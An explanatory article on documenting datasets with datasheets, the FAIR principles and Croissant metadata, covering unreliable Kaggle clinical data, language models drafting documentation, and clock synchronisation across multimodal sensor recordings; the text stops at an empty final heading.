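# Documenting datasets and judging their worth: datasheets, the FAIR principles and Croissant metadata

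## What the three standards are and what each is for

Datasheets for datasets, the FAIR principles and Croissant are three ways of recording what a dataset contains, where it came from and how others may use it. The FAIR principles (Findable, Accessible, Interoperable, Reusable), introduced in 2016, are a list of aims for anyone who publishes research data. Datasheets, introduced in 2018, are documents in which a dataset's makers answer a set list of questions for its future users. Croissant, released in 2024, is a file format that lets software find, open and interpret a dataset without a person's help. FAIR grew out of the sharing of scientific data in general, while datasheets and Croissant come from machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples.

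### Datasets, examples, labels and metadata

A dataset is a collection of items that record the results of an activity such as measuring, observing or collecting. This is roughly the definition in the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from MLCommons, the consortium of companies and universities that maintains Croissant. Each item is called an example, and it may be a photograph, a row in a table, a paragraph of text or two seconds of video. People in different fields also call it an instance, a record or a sample. The number of examples is the sample size.

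A label is an answer attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "no stroke" for a patient's row in a table. A program that learns from labelled examples is trained to reproduce their labels, so it learns errors from wrong ones. People who assign labels are called annotators, and what they add is called annotation. Programs can also assign labels.

Metadata are information about a dataset. In a table of blood-pressure readings, the numbers are data, while the unit, the clinic, the year, whether the patients sat or stood, and the licence for using the table are metadata. Provenance is the part of the metadata that records where the data came from and what anyone did to them afterwards.

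### What goes wrong without a description

A file with three columns of numbers and no headings might record acceleration along three axes, but someone who downloads it can't tell whether the units are metres per second squared or multiples of gravity. Even a file with headings may not show who wore the sensor, whether the wearer agreed to publication, or whether someone has already removed the awkward readings. A person can write to the maker and hope for an answer, but a search engine or a training program can't.

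*The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar difficulty in biology. An imagined researcher has data on gene activity in a disease-causing organism and wants to compare them with other people's. The researcher needs to know where those data are, whether a search can filter by species, tissue and condition, whether the files will combine with their own, and whether the licence allows it. Finding out often takes specialists weeks or months. Wilkinson and colleagues think the technology is adequate and that the delay arises because people take too little care over data when they create and store them.

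Data without a description is also hard to trust. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two large datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, on Kaggle, a Google-owned site to which users upload data. Neither came with any account of when, where, why or how the data had been collected. The researchers found 125 published studies that had nevertheless built prediction models on the two datasets. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a patent for a medical device cited one. Both datasets scored zero on nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, according to the lead author's university, QUT (2026). Journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026.

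Some authors had supplied the missing origin themselves. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) lists several origins given for the same stroke data: clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, and electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey. The tables also looked suspicious because they had thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual in real hospital records. When critics raised the problem, one author cited 25 other articles that had used the same data. Kaggle's spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on its users to report metadata and provenance, and that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not for medical evidence. Gibson's team could not establish whether the patients ever existed, a question the uploader could have answered by stating where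 the data came from.

Even a dataset with a description can be unreliable. The creator of another Kaggle dataset, of faces that supposedly belong to stroke patients, claims it contains 1,024 images of "different patients". But it includes Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, and many of the images appear more than once.

### Where the three standards came from

The FAIR principles began at a 2014 workshop in Leiden, in the Netherlands, called "Jointly Designing a Data Fairport". Academics, publishers and companies there drafted a small set of principles for making data reusable. A working group from FORCE11, a community focused on scholarly communication, then refined the draft, and Wilkinson and colleagues published the result on 15 March 2016. It contains fifteen principles under the four headings.

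FAIR differed from earlier guidance in its concern for software as well as people. "The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship" calls for data to be "machine actionable", meaning that a program that encounters an unfamiliar dataset should be able to identify what kind of thing it is, judge whether it suits the task, check whether the licence and consent terms permit the use, and then act. The paper treats this as a matter of degree, since a program may recognise a file's type but be unable to read it, or read it but be unable to determine whether the use is permitted. The paper also states that the principles "are not, themselves, a standard or a specification", so FAIR is a standard only in the loose sense of something to measure up to.

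Data can be FAIR without being open. A hospital can publish a full description of its patient records, with clear rules for requesting access, and keep the records themselves closed. Wilkinson and colleagues already count that as a high degree of FAIRness. *Five views on the foundations of data science* makes the same point and describes FAIR as "a spectrum", with no single set of metrics that applies to everyone.

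Datasheets take their name from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues first posted as a draft on 23 March 2018, proposed the same for datasets. They spent about two years revising the questions. They tried them on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, then with product teams at two large American technology companies, and took advice from lawyers. The product teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them into other sections, such as those on collection and distribution. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the total at over fifty questions.

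A datasheet should give readers enough information to choose a dataset that fits their task. It is also meant to help the dataset's makers, because answering the questions forces them to think about assumptions and risks, ideally before they collect any data. For that reason, Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate the process.

Croissant is a standard way to describe how the files in a machine-learning dataset are organised. Benjelloun and Mattson (2024) announced it on 6 March 2024, complaining that every dataset arranges its files in its own way, so people lose a great deal of time working out how they fit together. Both worked at Google, and Mattson was also president of MLCommons. Their group started from schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines, and added terms for a dataset's files, the records inside them and the role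 of each field, such as which one holds the label. Croissant leaves the data files unchanged and puts a description beside them. Three large repositories, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, supported it from the start. MLCommons (2026) reported that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata by February 2026. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, added provenance and conditions of use in a form that software can check.

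Croissant draws on both FAIR and datasheets. In *Croissant*, the research paper on the format, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) named compliance with FAIR as a primary need for machine-learning data. They also pointed out that datasheets and similar documents are written in ordinary prose, which software has trouble processing. They addressed this with an extension, Croissant RAI (for "responsible AI"), which turns many of the datasheet's concerns, such as labelling and fairness, into fixed fields.

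However, repositories generate most basic Croissant descriptions by inspecting the files, and *CroissantMiner* (2026) notes that platform-generated metadata cover only the structural fields. Inspecting a file can show that a column contains whole numbers, but not who chose the volunteers. The figure of 700,000 is therefore better evidence that large platforms have adopted the format than that 700,000 teams have documented their datasets carefully.

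| | Datasheet | FAIR principles | Croissant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | People deciding whether to use a dataset | Data publishers, repositories and funders | Software, such as search engines and data loaders |
| Form | A prose document with over fifty questions | Fifteen short principles, with no template | A structured text file that accompanies the data |
| Question it answers | How did people make this dataset, and what is it good for? | Can people and machines find, obtain, combine and reuse these data? | Which files are there, how do they fit together, and under what licence? |
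| What it leaves out | A score, and a fixed structure for software | A file format, and a check that the data are correct | How people collected and labelled the data, unless the author fills in the RAI fields |

None of the three standards sets a minimum size or quality for a dataset. Gebru and colleagues ask how many instances a dataset has and whether it contains errors, but any truthful answer is acceptable. MLCommons requires every Croissant description to include a name, a licence, a creator, a publication date and a list of files, but not a count of examples. A dataset of ten mislabelled photographs could therefore have a complete datasheet and a valid Croissant file, and satisfy every FAIR principle.

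Researchers who work with FAIR data therefore measure quality separately from FAIRness. *FAIRness and data quality assessment of urban air quality monitoring datasets* assesses both for data from environmental agencies. *Sharing EHR data of patients with rare diseases for research* warns that converting hospital records into a FAIR form can introduce errors, which someone then has to look for.

### Two invented datasets

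Two invented datasets illustrate the differences. Each is meant to teach a program to recognise when a hand is gripping something.

The recorded set comes from a laboratory. Forty volunteers each spend an hour handling objects while a camera films them at 30 frames a second and a wrist sensor takes 100 motion readings a second. This gives 108,000 frames and 360,000 sensor readings per person, from two devices with separate clocks. The team cuts 50 clips per person, 2,000 in all, and two annotators independently label each clip "gripping" or "not gripping". The team can document who took part, what the volunteers agreed to and how often the annotators disagreed.

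The collector of the scraped set took 100,000 clips from about 10 million available on the web, and a program gave each clip one label. The set has no datasheet, so a user cannot tell how the collector chose the clips, who appears in them, whether the same video appears more than once, or how often the labels are wrong.

The scraped set has fifty times as many samples. It probably also shows far more people, rooms and objects than a laboratory could, which is a real advantage because the 2,000 laboratory clips show only forty people. But nobody outside the project can tell how much of this apparent advantage is real.

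### The claim about size, and its two senses

Many people who work with data would still prefer the recorded set, because documentation, synchronisation (the alignment of recordings from several sensors to one clock) and annotation quality can outweigh the number of examples. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) make part of this claim in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, where they write that quality "arguably matters more than quantity". They were discussing how conferences review dataset papers, and had heard of papers being rejected for small size alone. They argue that a dataset has to suffice for its stated purpose. A small one may do so, which a power analysis (a calculation of how many examples it takes to detect an effect of a given size) can show, while a very large one may not. Theirs is a position paper supported by anecdotes, so the evidence for the claim is limited.

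Makers of small datasets tend to argue that quality outweighs size. SOPHIAS, a real dataset similar to the recorded set, contains about 12 hours of synchronised recordings of students giving talks. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) justifies the dataset by its fine detail in time and the alignment of its different recordings, but concedes that the number of participants limits conclusions about people in general. A claim that quality outweighs size therefore needs to specify what the data will be used for. Twelve well-aligned hours may be plenty for studying how a speaker's gestures unfold from second to second.

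Documentation describes properties of the data, such as synchronisation and annotation quality. The claim that documentation can matter more than a dataset's size can mean two things.

In one sense, good documentation reveals the quality a dataset already has. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet's answers on composition help readers judge whether the data are complete and representative, and its answers on collection help them decide whether to believe the data. Writing a datasheet for the scraped set would leave its clips and labels unchanged, even if a third of the labels were wrong, but it would help users make a better choice about the set. Without a datasheet, the quality of the set is unknown, but not necessarily low. Users also have to read the datasheet to benefit from it, and Winata and colleagues think they seldom do.

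Documentation is also useful in itself. *Croissant Baker* (2026) points out that people can load a dataset with a valid Croissant description without writing code specific to it. Benjelloun and Mattson promised dataset authors that adopting the format "improves the value of their datasets", meaning that others would find and use the data with less effort. Sometimes the gain is larger than convenience. If the recorded set's metadata give the offset between the camera's clock and the sensor's, a user can match each frame to the movement of the wrist. Without the offset, the user must work out the match from the recordings, which may not be possible.

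The two senses need different evidence. For the first, one would inspect datasets and check whether the well-documented ones are better. Even a strong link would not prove that writing the documentation improved the data, because careful teams are likely to do both well. For the second, one would give people the same data with and without the documentation and compare what they manage to do.

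## Writing a datasheet

The published datasheet has 57 questions in seven groups, which cover a dataset from the first idea to the years after its release. Each group ends with "Any other comments?", which leaves 50 specific questions. Gebru and colleagues prefer an incomplete datasheet to none, so makers can skip questions that don't apply, add ones that their field needs, and write "unknown" where they have to.

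### How the questions took shape

The two trial datasets were Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for face recognition, and Pang and Lee's collection of film reviews. Other people had made both and documented them unusually well, so most answers were easy to find. Even so, the trial exposed gaps, repetition and unclear wording. The datasheet's writers could not answer some questions about the film reviews and recorded those answers as unknown.

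The tests with product teams led to bigger changes. Teams gave one-word answers when a question allowed it, so the researchers reworded the questions to discourage a plain yes or no. Many still begin as yes/no questions but then add a request such as "If so, please describe how." The researchers also added the group of questions on uses and broke up the group on law and ethics.

On the lawyers' advice, Gebru and colleagues removed every question that asked directly whether a dataset complied with regulations. They replaced these with factual questions, such as whether the people in the data were notified, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw. An engineer can answer these without making a legal judgment, and a lawyer can use the answers to judge compliance. The January 2020 draft also included a question about how much computing, money and energy the collection used, but the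 published version covers only who funded it.

### The seven groups

| Group | Questions, without "Any other comments?" | When to deal with them |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | No set time |
| Composition | 15 | Read before collecting any data, answer afterwards |
| Collection process | 11 | Read before collecting any data, answer afterwards |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Read before starting this work, answer afterwards |
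| Uses | 5 | No set time |
| Distribution | 6 | Answer before release |
| Maintenance | 7 | Answer before release |

The 2020 draft has a simpler rule, which is to read every question before collecting any data and answer each one when its stage arrives. Reading early matters because some answers depend on decisions that can't be made later. For example, one question is whether people who consented can later withdraw their consent. A team that has read it before recruiting can give each volunteer a code, store the code with each of that person's clips, and delete those clips on request. Without codes, the team may be unable to find them.

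The motivation questions cover why the dataset exists, who made it and on whose behalf, and who funded it. A useful answer names a specific task. According to the trial datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the photographs are for deciding whether two pictures show the same person when nobody has controlled the pose, lighting or clothing. Someone who wants to estimate people's ages can see from this that the dataset was made for a different task, which they couldn't tell from a stated purpose like "to advance research on faces".

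Composition is the longest group. Makers explain what one example is, how many there are, what each contains, whether it has a label, and what is missing. They describe errors, confidential or offensive material, and any dependence on outside sources. The scraped set would have such a dependence if its collector published links instead of the clips, and it would shrink whenever someone took down a video. If the data relate to people, makers also state which groups appear, whether anyone is identifiable, and whether the data reveal sensitive facts such as health or religion.

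The composition questions about relationships between examples and about recommended splits are best answered together. The recorded set has 50 clips of each volunteer. If a user divides the clips at random into training and test sets, the same hands will appear in both, and the program's test score will probably be higher than it would be on new people. A useful answer includes a warning about this and recommends a split by person, such as 30 volunteers for training and 10 for testing.

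In the collection group of questions, makers describe the instruments and how they validated them, the sampling strategy, the people who did the work and their pay, any ethical review, and the dates. Gebru and colleagues ask for both the date of collection and the date the data was created if they differ, because a collector may gather in one week videos that people filmed over ten years. For data about people, the best answers reproduce the exact wording of the notice and the consent form. If a datasheet says only "Participants gave informed consent", a company can't tell whether the volunteers agreed to commercial use.

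For the preprocessing questions, makers list what they did to the raw data, say whether they kept the raw version, and link to the software they used. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text reduced to a "bag of words", a list of the words without their order, which is useless for any task that depends on order. If each clip in the recorded set lasts two seconds, the 2,000 clips make up about 3% of the 40 hours of recordings. A team that discards the rest rules out almost every later study of how a grip begins and ends.

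Makers answer the questions on uses by listing what people have already done with the data, what else they might do with it, and what they should avoid. A good answer about uses to avoid includes a reason: "Do not use these clips to assess patients after a stroke, because none of the volunteers had an impaired hand." The distribution questions cover who will receive the data, how and when, under which licence, and with what restrictions from third parties or export law.

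The last section of a datasheet covers maintenance, which dataset makers often neglect. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 popular datasets and found maintenance among the worst-documented topics. The questions cover who hosts the data, how to reach them, whether there is a list of corrections, what happens to old versions, and whether outsiders can contribute. "We will update the dataset as necessary" commits nobody to anything. A useful answer gives a contact address that will still work after a doctoral student's contract ends, and a date until which someone will correct errors.

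### Weak and good answers

The recorded set can show the difference between weak and good answers, with some invented details. Of the 57 questions, only one asks for the number of examples: "How many instances are there in total". A weak answer is "2,000". A better one would be:

> "The dataset contains 2,000 two-second clips, 50 from each of 40 people. We also release the full recordings, which contain 4.32 million video frames and 14.4 million sensor readings."

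All four numbers are true, and someone writing a press release could choose whichever sounds best. Someone who wants to know whether the program will work on a stranger's hand needs the smallest, 40. A single total is also of little use for data that arrive continuously, and the 2020 draft suggests giving the number of examples per second for such data.

The sampling question begins "Does the dataset contain all possible instances or is it a sample", and makers then describe the larger set and how they checked that the sample represents it. A weak answer:

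> "It is a sample. We recruited a diverse group of volunteers and selected representative clips."

A good answer:

> "It is a sample of both people and clips. The 40 people answered a notice at one university. They are 19 to 34 years old, 37 of them are right-handed, and none reported a hand injury, so they do not represent adults in general. A program picked 50 two-second clips at random from each person's hour. We did not check whether rare grips, such as holding a needle, appear in the clips."

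Readers cannot check the words "diverse" and "representative". The good answer makes the dataset look worse but is much more useful. A company that designs artificial hands for older people would learn from that answer that it needs other data.

The third question is "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" A weak answer:

> "We checked all labels carefully and the remaining noise is minimal."

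A good answer:

> "Yes. The two annotators disagreed on 200 of the 2,000 clips. A third person decided those, and we release all the labels. In 36 clips the wrist sensor lost signal part of the time, and a column marks those clips. We have not searched for near-identical clips."

An even better answer would correct the rate of agreement for chance.

Some datasheets describe specific errors found in the data. *HALLMARK* (2026) is a set of 2,072 literature references, 826 genuine and 1,246 invented, for testing software that detects made-up citations. According to its datasheet, its makers rechecked the references against live databases and found that they had labelled some real papers as invented. They corrected the labels and published a log of every change, so readers can look up which entries were affected.

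People who did not make a dataset can also write its datasheet, as Gebru's team did for the faces and the film reviews. An outsider documenting the scraped set could state that it has 100,000 clips with one automatic label each, but would have to write "unknown" for the sampling strategy, consent and label errors. The datasheet would still help, because those unknowns would warn potential users. But a datasheet contains only its writer's claims, and Gebru and colleagues noted in the 2020 draft that it does not prove what a dataset contains.

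### Data statements, nutrition labels and Data Cards

Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, are one of several formats related to datasheets. According to *Right the docs* (2023), they record who the speakers and annotators were, and the domain and context of the speech or text. They describe the annotators because a remark may seem rude to one group of people and friendly to another. Gebru and colleagues regard data statements as a supplement that makers of language datasets can include in a datasheet.

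*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland et al., 2018) proposed a standard summary of a dataset's "ingredients", modelled on food labels. The summary combines text with statistics that software computes from the data. Later versions rely more on icons and interactive panels. *Data Cards* (2022), by Pushkarna and two colleagues at Google, introduced structured summaries for readers with varied backgrounds. Teams can adapt the template to their own needs.

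Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, broke five such templates into the individual items of information they call for. The templates were datasheets, labels, Data Cards, Healthsheets (which adapt the datasheet to medical data) and a set of documents modelled on software development. They found 138 distinct items, 76 of which appear in only one template. The datasheet had 47 items, only one of them unique to it. The Data Card had 53, of which 28 were unique, including statistics for each column and the handling of outliers. Only the nutrition label has items for who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the data.

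The choice therefore depends on the reader. A datasheet covers what the formats share, and someone who has written one has much of the material for a nutrition label or a Healthsheet. A Data Card requires further work on the statistics. None of the five formats includes a prompt about bias that the labelling itself may have introduced, though describing it is one of the recommendations for health data that Heinke's team used as a standard. The recorded set's makers would have to add that under "Any other comments?".

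### Can a program write it?

Documenting a dataset well is slow. Heinke and colleagues' Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset took more than 15 people over two months to write. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, can draft a similar document in minutes.

In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues also object to automating datasheets for a practical reason: makers who write them by hand can still change how they collect, distribute or maintain the data. A program that fills in the answers after release doesn't give them that chance.

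The objection is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, which proposed 51 tools. People fill in 25 of these by hand, 17 combine human text with software, and 9 are almost fully automatic. When designers introduced tools meant to prompt reflection, they generally offered no evidence that users reflected more or that the datasets improved. Other researchers later supplied some for the more widely adopted tools. Designers of automatic tools offered no better evidence of benefits, and their tools tended to record whatever was easy for a machine to read. The reviewers' example is a shortened datasheet format whose designers dropped the reflective questions without discussing the loss.

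How well a program documents a dataset depends largely on what it has to work from, and data files are the easiest source. Croissant descriptions that *Croissant Baker* generated directly from files agreed with reference descriptions on 97–100% of the points compared. The tool runs on the owner's computer, so hospitals can use it on records they are not allowed to upload. For tables, *AutoDDG* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes a summary of the contents and has a language model turn it into a readable description. Both methods suit the datasheet's composition questions about columns, formats and missing values.

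*Less Is More?* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information about a dataset a language model needs to write a good catalogue description. Four small, freely available models described 252 datasets, made up of 1,336 table files, from London's open data portal. They described each dataset from its title alone, from its title and column headings, and from its title, headings and a few rows of data. Another language model scored every description from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including a clear overview, provenance, limitations and plain language.

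Adding column headings to the title lowered the average score of all four models, by 0.07 to 0.22 points. Adding sample rows as well raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.12 points, but all four models still scored lower than with the title alone. Gan and colleagues think that headings lead the models to list technical terms instead of explaining what the data are for. The scoring model also usually chose the machine-written text over the publisher's own, in 224 of 240 cases for the strongest model and 132 of 180 for the weakest.

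These scores measure how good a description sounds, not whether it is true. Given only a title, the models wrote fluent descriptions that could include details with no basis in it, such as how often the publisher updates the data. For a dataset called "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", one model made up variables and data sources. When another model, Qwen, had only titles, 12% of its statements were about provenance, compared with 1% when it also had headings and rows. Titles reveal very little about provenance, so much of that 12% was probably guesswork. Gan and colleagues warn that a scoring model may favour the long, complete-sounding prose that language models write, and they had no human readers to compare it with. The differences are also small for a five-point scale. The study is therefore weak evidence that headings make descriptions worse for people, though it is good evidence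 that a model will fill gaps with plausible text.

This is a serious danger for the scraped set. A model given only a title such as "Hands gripping objects, 100,000 clips" might well describe a careful collection process that never took place, which would be worse for a user than no description.

Models do better when they can read a paper about the dataset. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues tested this on 12 papers in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024). For *CroissantMiner* (2026), researchers assembled 602 papers, had 22 people check the reference answers for 102 of them, and tested 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. Each system had to fill 30 Croissant fields, 20 of which cover matters such as collection, labelling and limits. The best system, a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that read the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. Versions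 that split the job into several steps scored lower and cost more.

Of the checkers' complaints about the first machine drafts, 43% concerned incomplete answers, 19.5% information in the wrong field, and only 9.7% invented information. But the papers lacked the information needed for 27.7% of all fields, and for 35.6% of those on collection, labelling and limits. Fewer than a quarter of all the papers gave the period of collection. The right response is to leave such fields empty. Newer models will presumably score higher, but they can't extract information that a paper doesn't contain.

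Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *MetaGAI*, which tested ten language models on 2,541 sets of documents. The models wrote summaries of AI models and of datasets from research papers. All ten did worse on datasets, which the researchers attribute to papers treating datasets as a side issue. On average, the models filled over 70% of the fields on plain technical matters but fewer than half of those on ethics and maintenance. The exact figures are uncertain because language models also wrote the reference answers, and people checked only a sample. The weakness on maintenance makes sense, though, since answers about maintenance are largely promises, which a model can't make for a team.

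Readers may not notice that a machine wrote the text. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people, mostly librarians and data specialists, judged plans of the kind that American medical researchers submit to explain how they will handle their data. Only 3 recognised the plan by OpenAI's GPT as machine-written, while 15 recognised the one by Meta's Llama. So a polished datasheet doesn't show that its makers thought about the answers.

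*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2026) has language models draft descriptions of AI tests from several sources, then uses a separate tool to check the individual claims for factual accuracy. Zhang and Li's team recommends treating any generated document as a draft for people to review. Checking against sources catches invented claims, but it doesn't help with facts that no source contains.

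Gebru's objection therefore applies to some questions much more than others. In the recorded set, a program can count the clips, list the columns and find the 36 sensor failures, probably more reliably than a tired researcher. A language model can draft the description of the equipment from the laboratory's protocol, and someone on the team can correct it. But only the team knows that it recruited through one university notice, and only it can decide which uses to advise against and who will answer emails in five years. The team also has to consider the questions about sampling and consent before the first volunteer arrives, when there is no paper for a model to read.

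## Synchronising recordings from several sensors

A team also has to plan synchronisation before the first volunteer arrives, because some timing errors cannot be detected from the files. In the recorded set, a user can match a video frame with the wrist sensor's readings only if the two clocks agree or the user knows the offset between them.

Some findings depend on precise synchronisation. In *PULSE*, Liang, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 40 volunteers doing everyday tasks such as packing a suitcase. They combined five kinds of data: body motion from optical cameras, muscle activity from the right forearm, eye movements, readings from motion sensors on the hands, and finger pressure. In 458 clean grasps, the forearm muscles became active on average 580 milliseconds (ms) before contact, and the hand started moving 627 ms before it. The median gap between the two was 35 ms. An error of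 a few tens of milliseconds between the muscle sensor and the cameras could create or hide that gap, but not the half-second lead over contact.

### Offset, drift and jitter

An offset is a constant difference between two clocks, such as 200 ms. Drift is a difference that changes over time because the clocks run at slightly different speeds. Jitter is random variation in the time stamps from one reading to the next, for example because a computer was busy when a reading arrived. Kothe, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *The lab streaming layer for synchronized multimodal recording*, similarly split timing error into constant, slow-varying and noise components, and correct each separately.

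Drift is easy to underestimate. Suppose the wrist sensor's clock runs 50 parts per million faster than the camera's, an ordinary error for a cheap quartz clock. It gains 3 ms a minute, and over an hour it gains

3,600 seconds × 0.00005 = 0.18 seconds, or 180 ms.

In 180 ms the camera takes 5.4 frames, the sensor takes 18 readings, and a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 18 centimetres.

Suppose an annotator marks a grip in the video from 3,590 to 3,591 seconds, near the end of the hour. When the fingers close, the sensor's clock already shows 3,590.18. A user who selects the sensor readings with stamps from 3,590 to 3,591 therefore gets readings that the sensor took 180 ms too early. The first 18 of these 100 readings come from the reach towards the object but are labelled "gripping". The last 18 readings of the real grip fall outside the selection and are labelled "not gripping". A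 program trained on these data will learn to label part of the reach as gripping.

The recorded set has one label for each two-second clip, so the error would affect it less. Of a clip's 200 readings, 18 (9%) would come from before the clip, and clips from the first minute would be misaligned by at most 3 ms. The error grows during the session, so if every volunteer handled the small objects last, the labels for small objects would be the least accurate.

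A row count can sometimes reveal drift. A sensor that runs 50 parts per million fast takes 360,018 readings in an hour instead of 360,000, although a few lost readings would hide the surplus.

Clocks don't always drift steadily. *The Metrology Atlas* (2026) examines VitalDB, a collection of signals from patients in surgery. In one 8.7-hour recording, the offsets between the brain and heart signals and between the ventilator and the patient monitor each wandered by hundreds of milliseconds. Both offsets jumped whenever a device corrected its clock. No clock in VitalDB can serve as the true time, because researchers can only compare each one with another that also drifts.

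### Five ways to synchronise

A shared hardware trigger is the most precise method and usually the most expensive. One device sends an electrical pulse to the others, and each records the pulse next to its own data. According to Kothe and colleagues, recent hardware can time such events to within tens of microseconds. But every device needs an input for the pulse, which many consumer devices lack, and someone has to build and maintain the connections. Kothe and colleagues warn that devices sharing only a start and a stop signal can drift apart by many milliseconds within minutes, so the pulse has to repeat often. If a cable comes loose, the recordings will contain different numbers of pulses, which a short program can check for after each session.

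Network time protocols set the clocks of computers by exchanging messages. With the Network Time Protocol (NTP), a computer notes when it sends a request (t1), the server notes when the request arrives (t2) and when it replies (t3), and the computer notes when the reply arrives (t4). The estimated offset is

((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2.

This assumes that both messages take equally long. If the request takes 30 ms and the reply takes 10 ms, the estimate is wrong by 10 ms. Such differences are more likely on busy or wireless networks, and they show up as a clock that jumps or even runs backwards when the computer corrects it. The Precision Time Protocol is more accurate but needs dedicated hardware. Both protocols set the computer's clock, so they don't help if a wrist sensor timestamps its readings with its own clock.

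Lab Streaming Layer (LSL) is free software that Kothe started in 2012 at the University of California San Diego, and it works with more than 150 classes of device. Each device sends its data over the laboratory's network. LSL regularly measures the offsets between the computers' clocks with messages similar to NTP's so that it can correct for drift. It also compensates for jitter and can keep streams aligned to about a millisecond.

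However, LSL detects a reading only when it reaches a computer. If the wrist sensor stores 40 ms of readings before sending them, every reading will be stamped 40 ms late, and nothing in the file will look wrong. Kothe and colleagues therefore advise measuring this delay at least once for every device, so that the software can subtract it. For the recorded set, the team could film someone tapping the sensor on a table, then compare the time of the tap in the video with the time of the spike in the readings.

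A visible or audible event is a very cheap way to synchronise recordings. Film crews use a clapperboard, and a volunteer can simply clap, which shows up in the video and as a spike in the wrist sensor's data. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 ms apart, so a single clap gives only a rough match. For *Hoi!*, a dataset on handling jointed objects, researchers showed every camera a QR code that contained the current time and changed 25 times a second. *Hoi!* (2025) reports an accuracy of roughly 10–25 ms per stream, calculated from the frame rates. However, a QR code cannot be used to synchronise a wrist sensor.

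One event corrects the offset but not the drift. A second event at the end of the session lets the team fit a straight line between the two, which corrects a clock that runs fast at a constant rate. A third event in the middle checks the fit. If the line misses it, the clock changed speed or jumped during the session.

Cross-correlation can align recordings afterwards, without any preparation. A program slides one recording past the other and, at each shift, multiplies each pair of overlapping values and adds up the products. The sum is largest where the patterns line up. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* describes using this method to align webcam sound with sound from a separate microphone in SOPHIAS, the collection of student talks. The program found one shift for each pair of recordings and padded or trimmed one track to match.

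A single time shift can't correct drift. An average individual talk in SOPHIAS, including questions, lasts about 16 minutes. Two clocks whose rates differed by 50 parts per million would move 49 ms apart in that time. Calculating the shift separately for each minute would reveal the drift as a steady increase.

Cross-correlation also fails on repetitive movement. If someone stirs a cup twice a second, the recordings match well at every half-second shift, so the sums have several peaks of nearly equal height. Cross-correlation also works poorly when the sensors measure different things, so to align the camera with the wrist sensor, the team would first have to extract the wrist's movement from the video.

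If the makers of a dataset don't align its recordings, users have to. *Ego-METAS* (2026) describes how researchers who reused two published cooking datasets had to align them again. In CMU-MMAC, the sound and motion data were out of sync with the video and annotations, so the researchers applied corrections from earlier work. In CaptainCook4D, the camera and headset had no common hardware clock, so they matched the two videos by their visual features, then checked and refined the result by hand, frame by frame.

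### How published datasets were synchronised

For PULSE, Liang and colleagues used each device's recorded start time to place all five streams on a common timeline at 100 readings a second. Their comparison of datasets marks PULSE as having no hardware synchronisation. They publish the start and end time of every stream in every recording, but their description of the method gives no measured offset. Clock drift matters little here because no task recording lasts more than four minutes. In that time, a clock running 50 parts per million fast gains 12 ms, or about one reading. A wrong start time is the greater risk because it would shift a whole stream.

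CUHK-X contains 58,445 samples of 30 people performing 40 everyday actions, recorded by cameras, radar and five motion sensors on the body. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset and Benchmarks for Human Activity Scene Understanding*, used the host computer's clock as the reference and a director's board to mark the start and end. They describe the alignment as accurate "to a high degree", but their description of the method gives no figure. People labelled the actions frame by frame in the video, so any offset between the video and the motion sensors would put the labels on the wrong sensor readings.

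EASE-TSD, a dataset of people setting a table, uses LSL. In *EASELAN*, Rammohan, Meier and colleagues (2025) report eight streams from 22 sensors, including cameras, eye tracking, and muscle and brain signals. LSL suits this mixture well, but their description of the dataset gives neither the delay inside each device nor the remaining timing error. They recorded 100 participants, but data from only 78 sessions are available. They don't explain the difference, so users can't tell whether timing problems contributed to it.

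*EgoInertia-MI* (Alhamdoosh, Pala and colleagues, 2026) used the same start-time method as PULSE for much longer sessions. Healthy volunteers imitated movement disorders while wearing a chest camera and sensors on the wrist and leg. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, enough for a clock that is 50 parts per million fast to gain 60 ms. That hardly matters for the dataset's main purpose, judging the severity of an impairment from five-second clips, but it would matter when comparing a tremor in the video with the same tremor at the wrist. A tremor of 10 shakes a second repeats every 100 ms, so a 60 ms error would put the two more than half a cycle apart.

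### What misalignment costs a model

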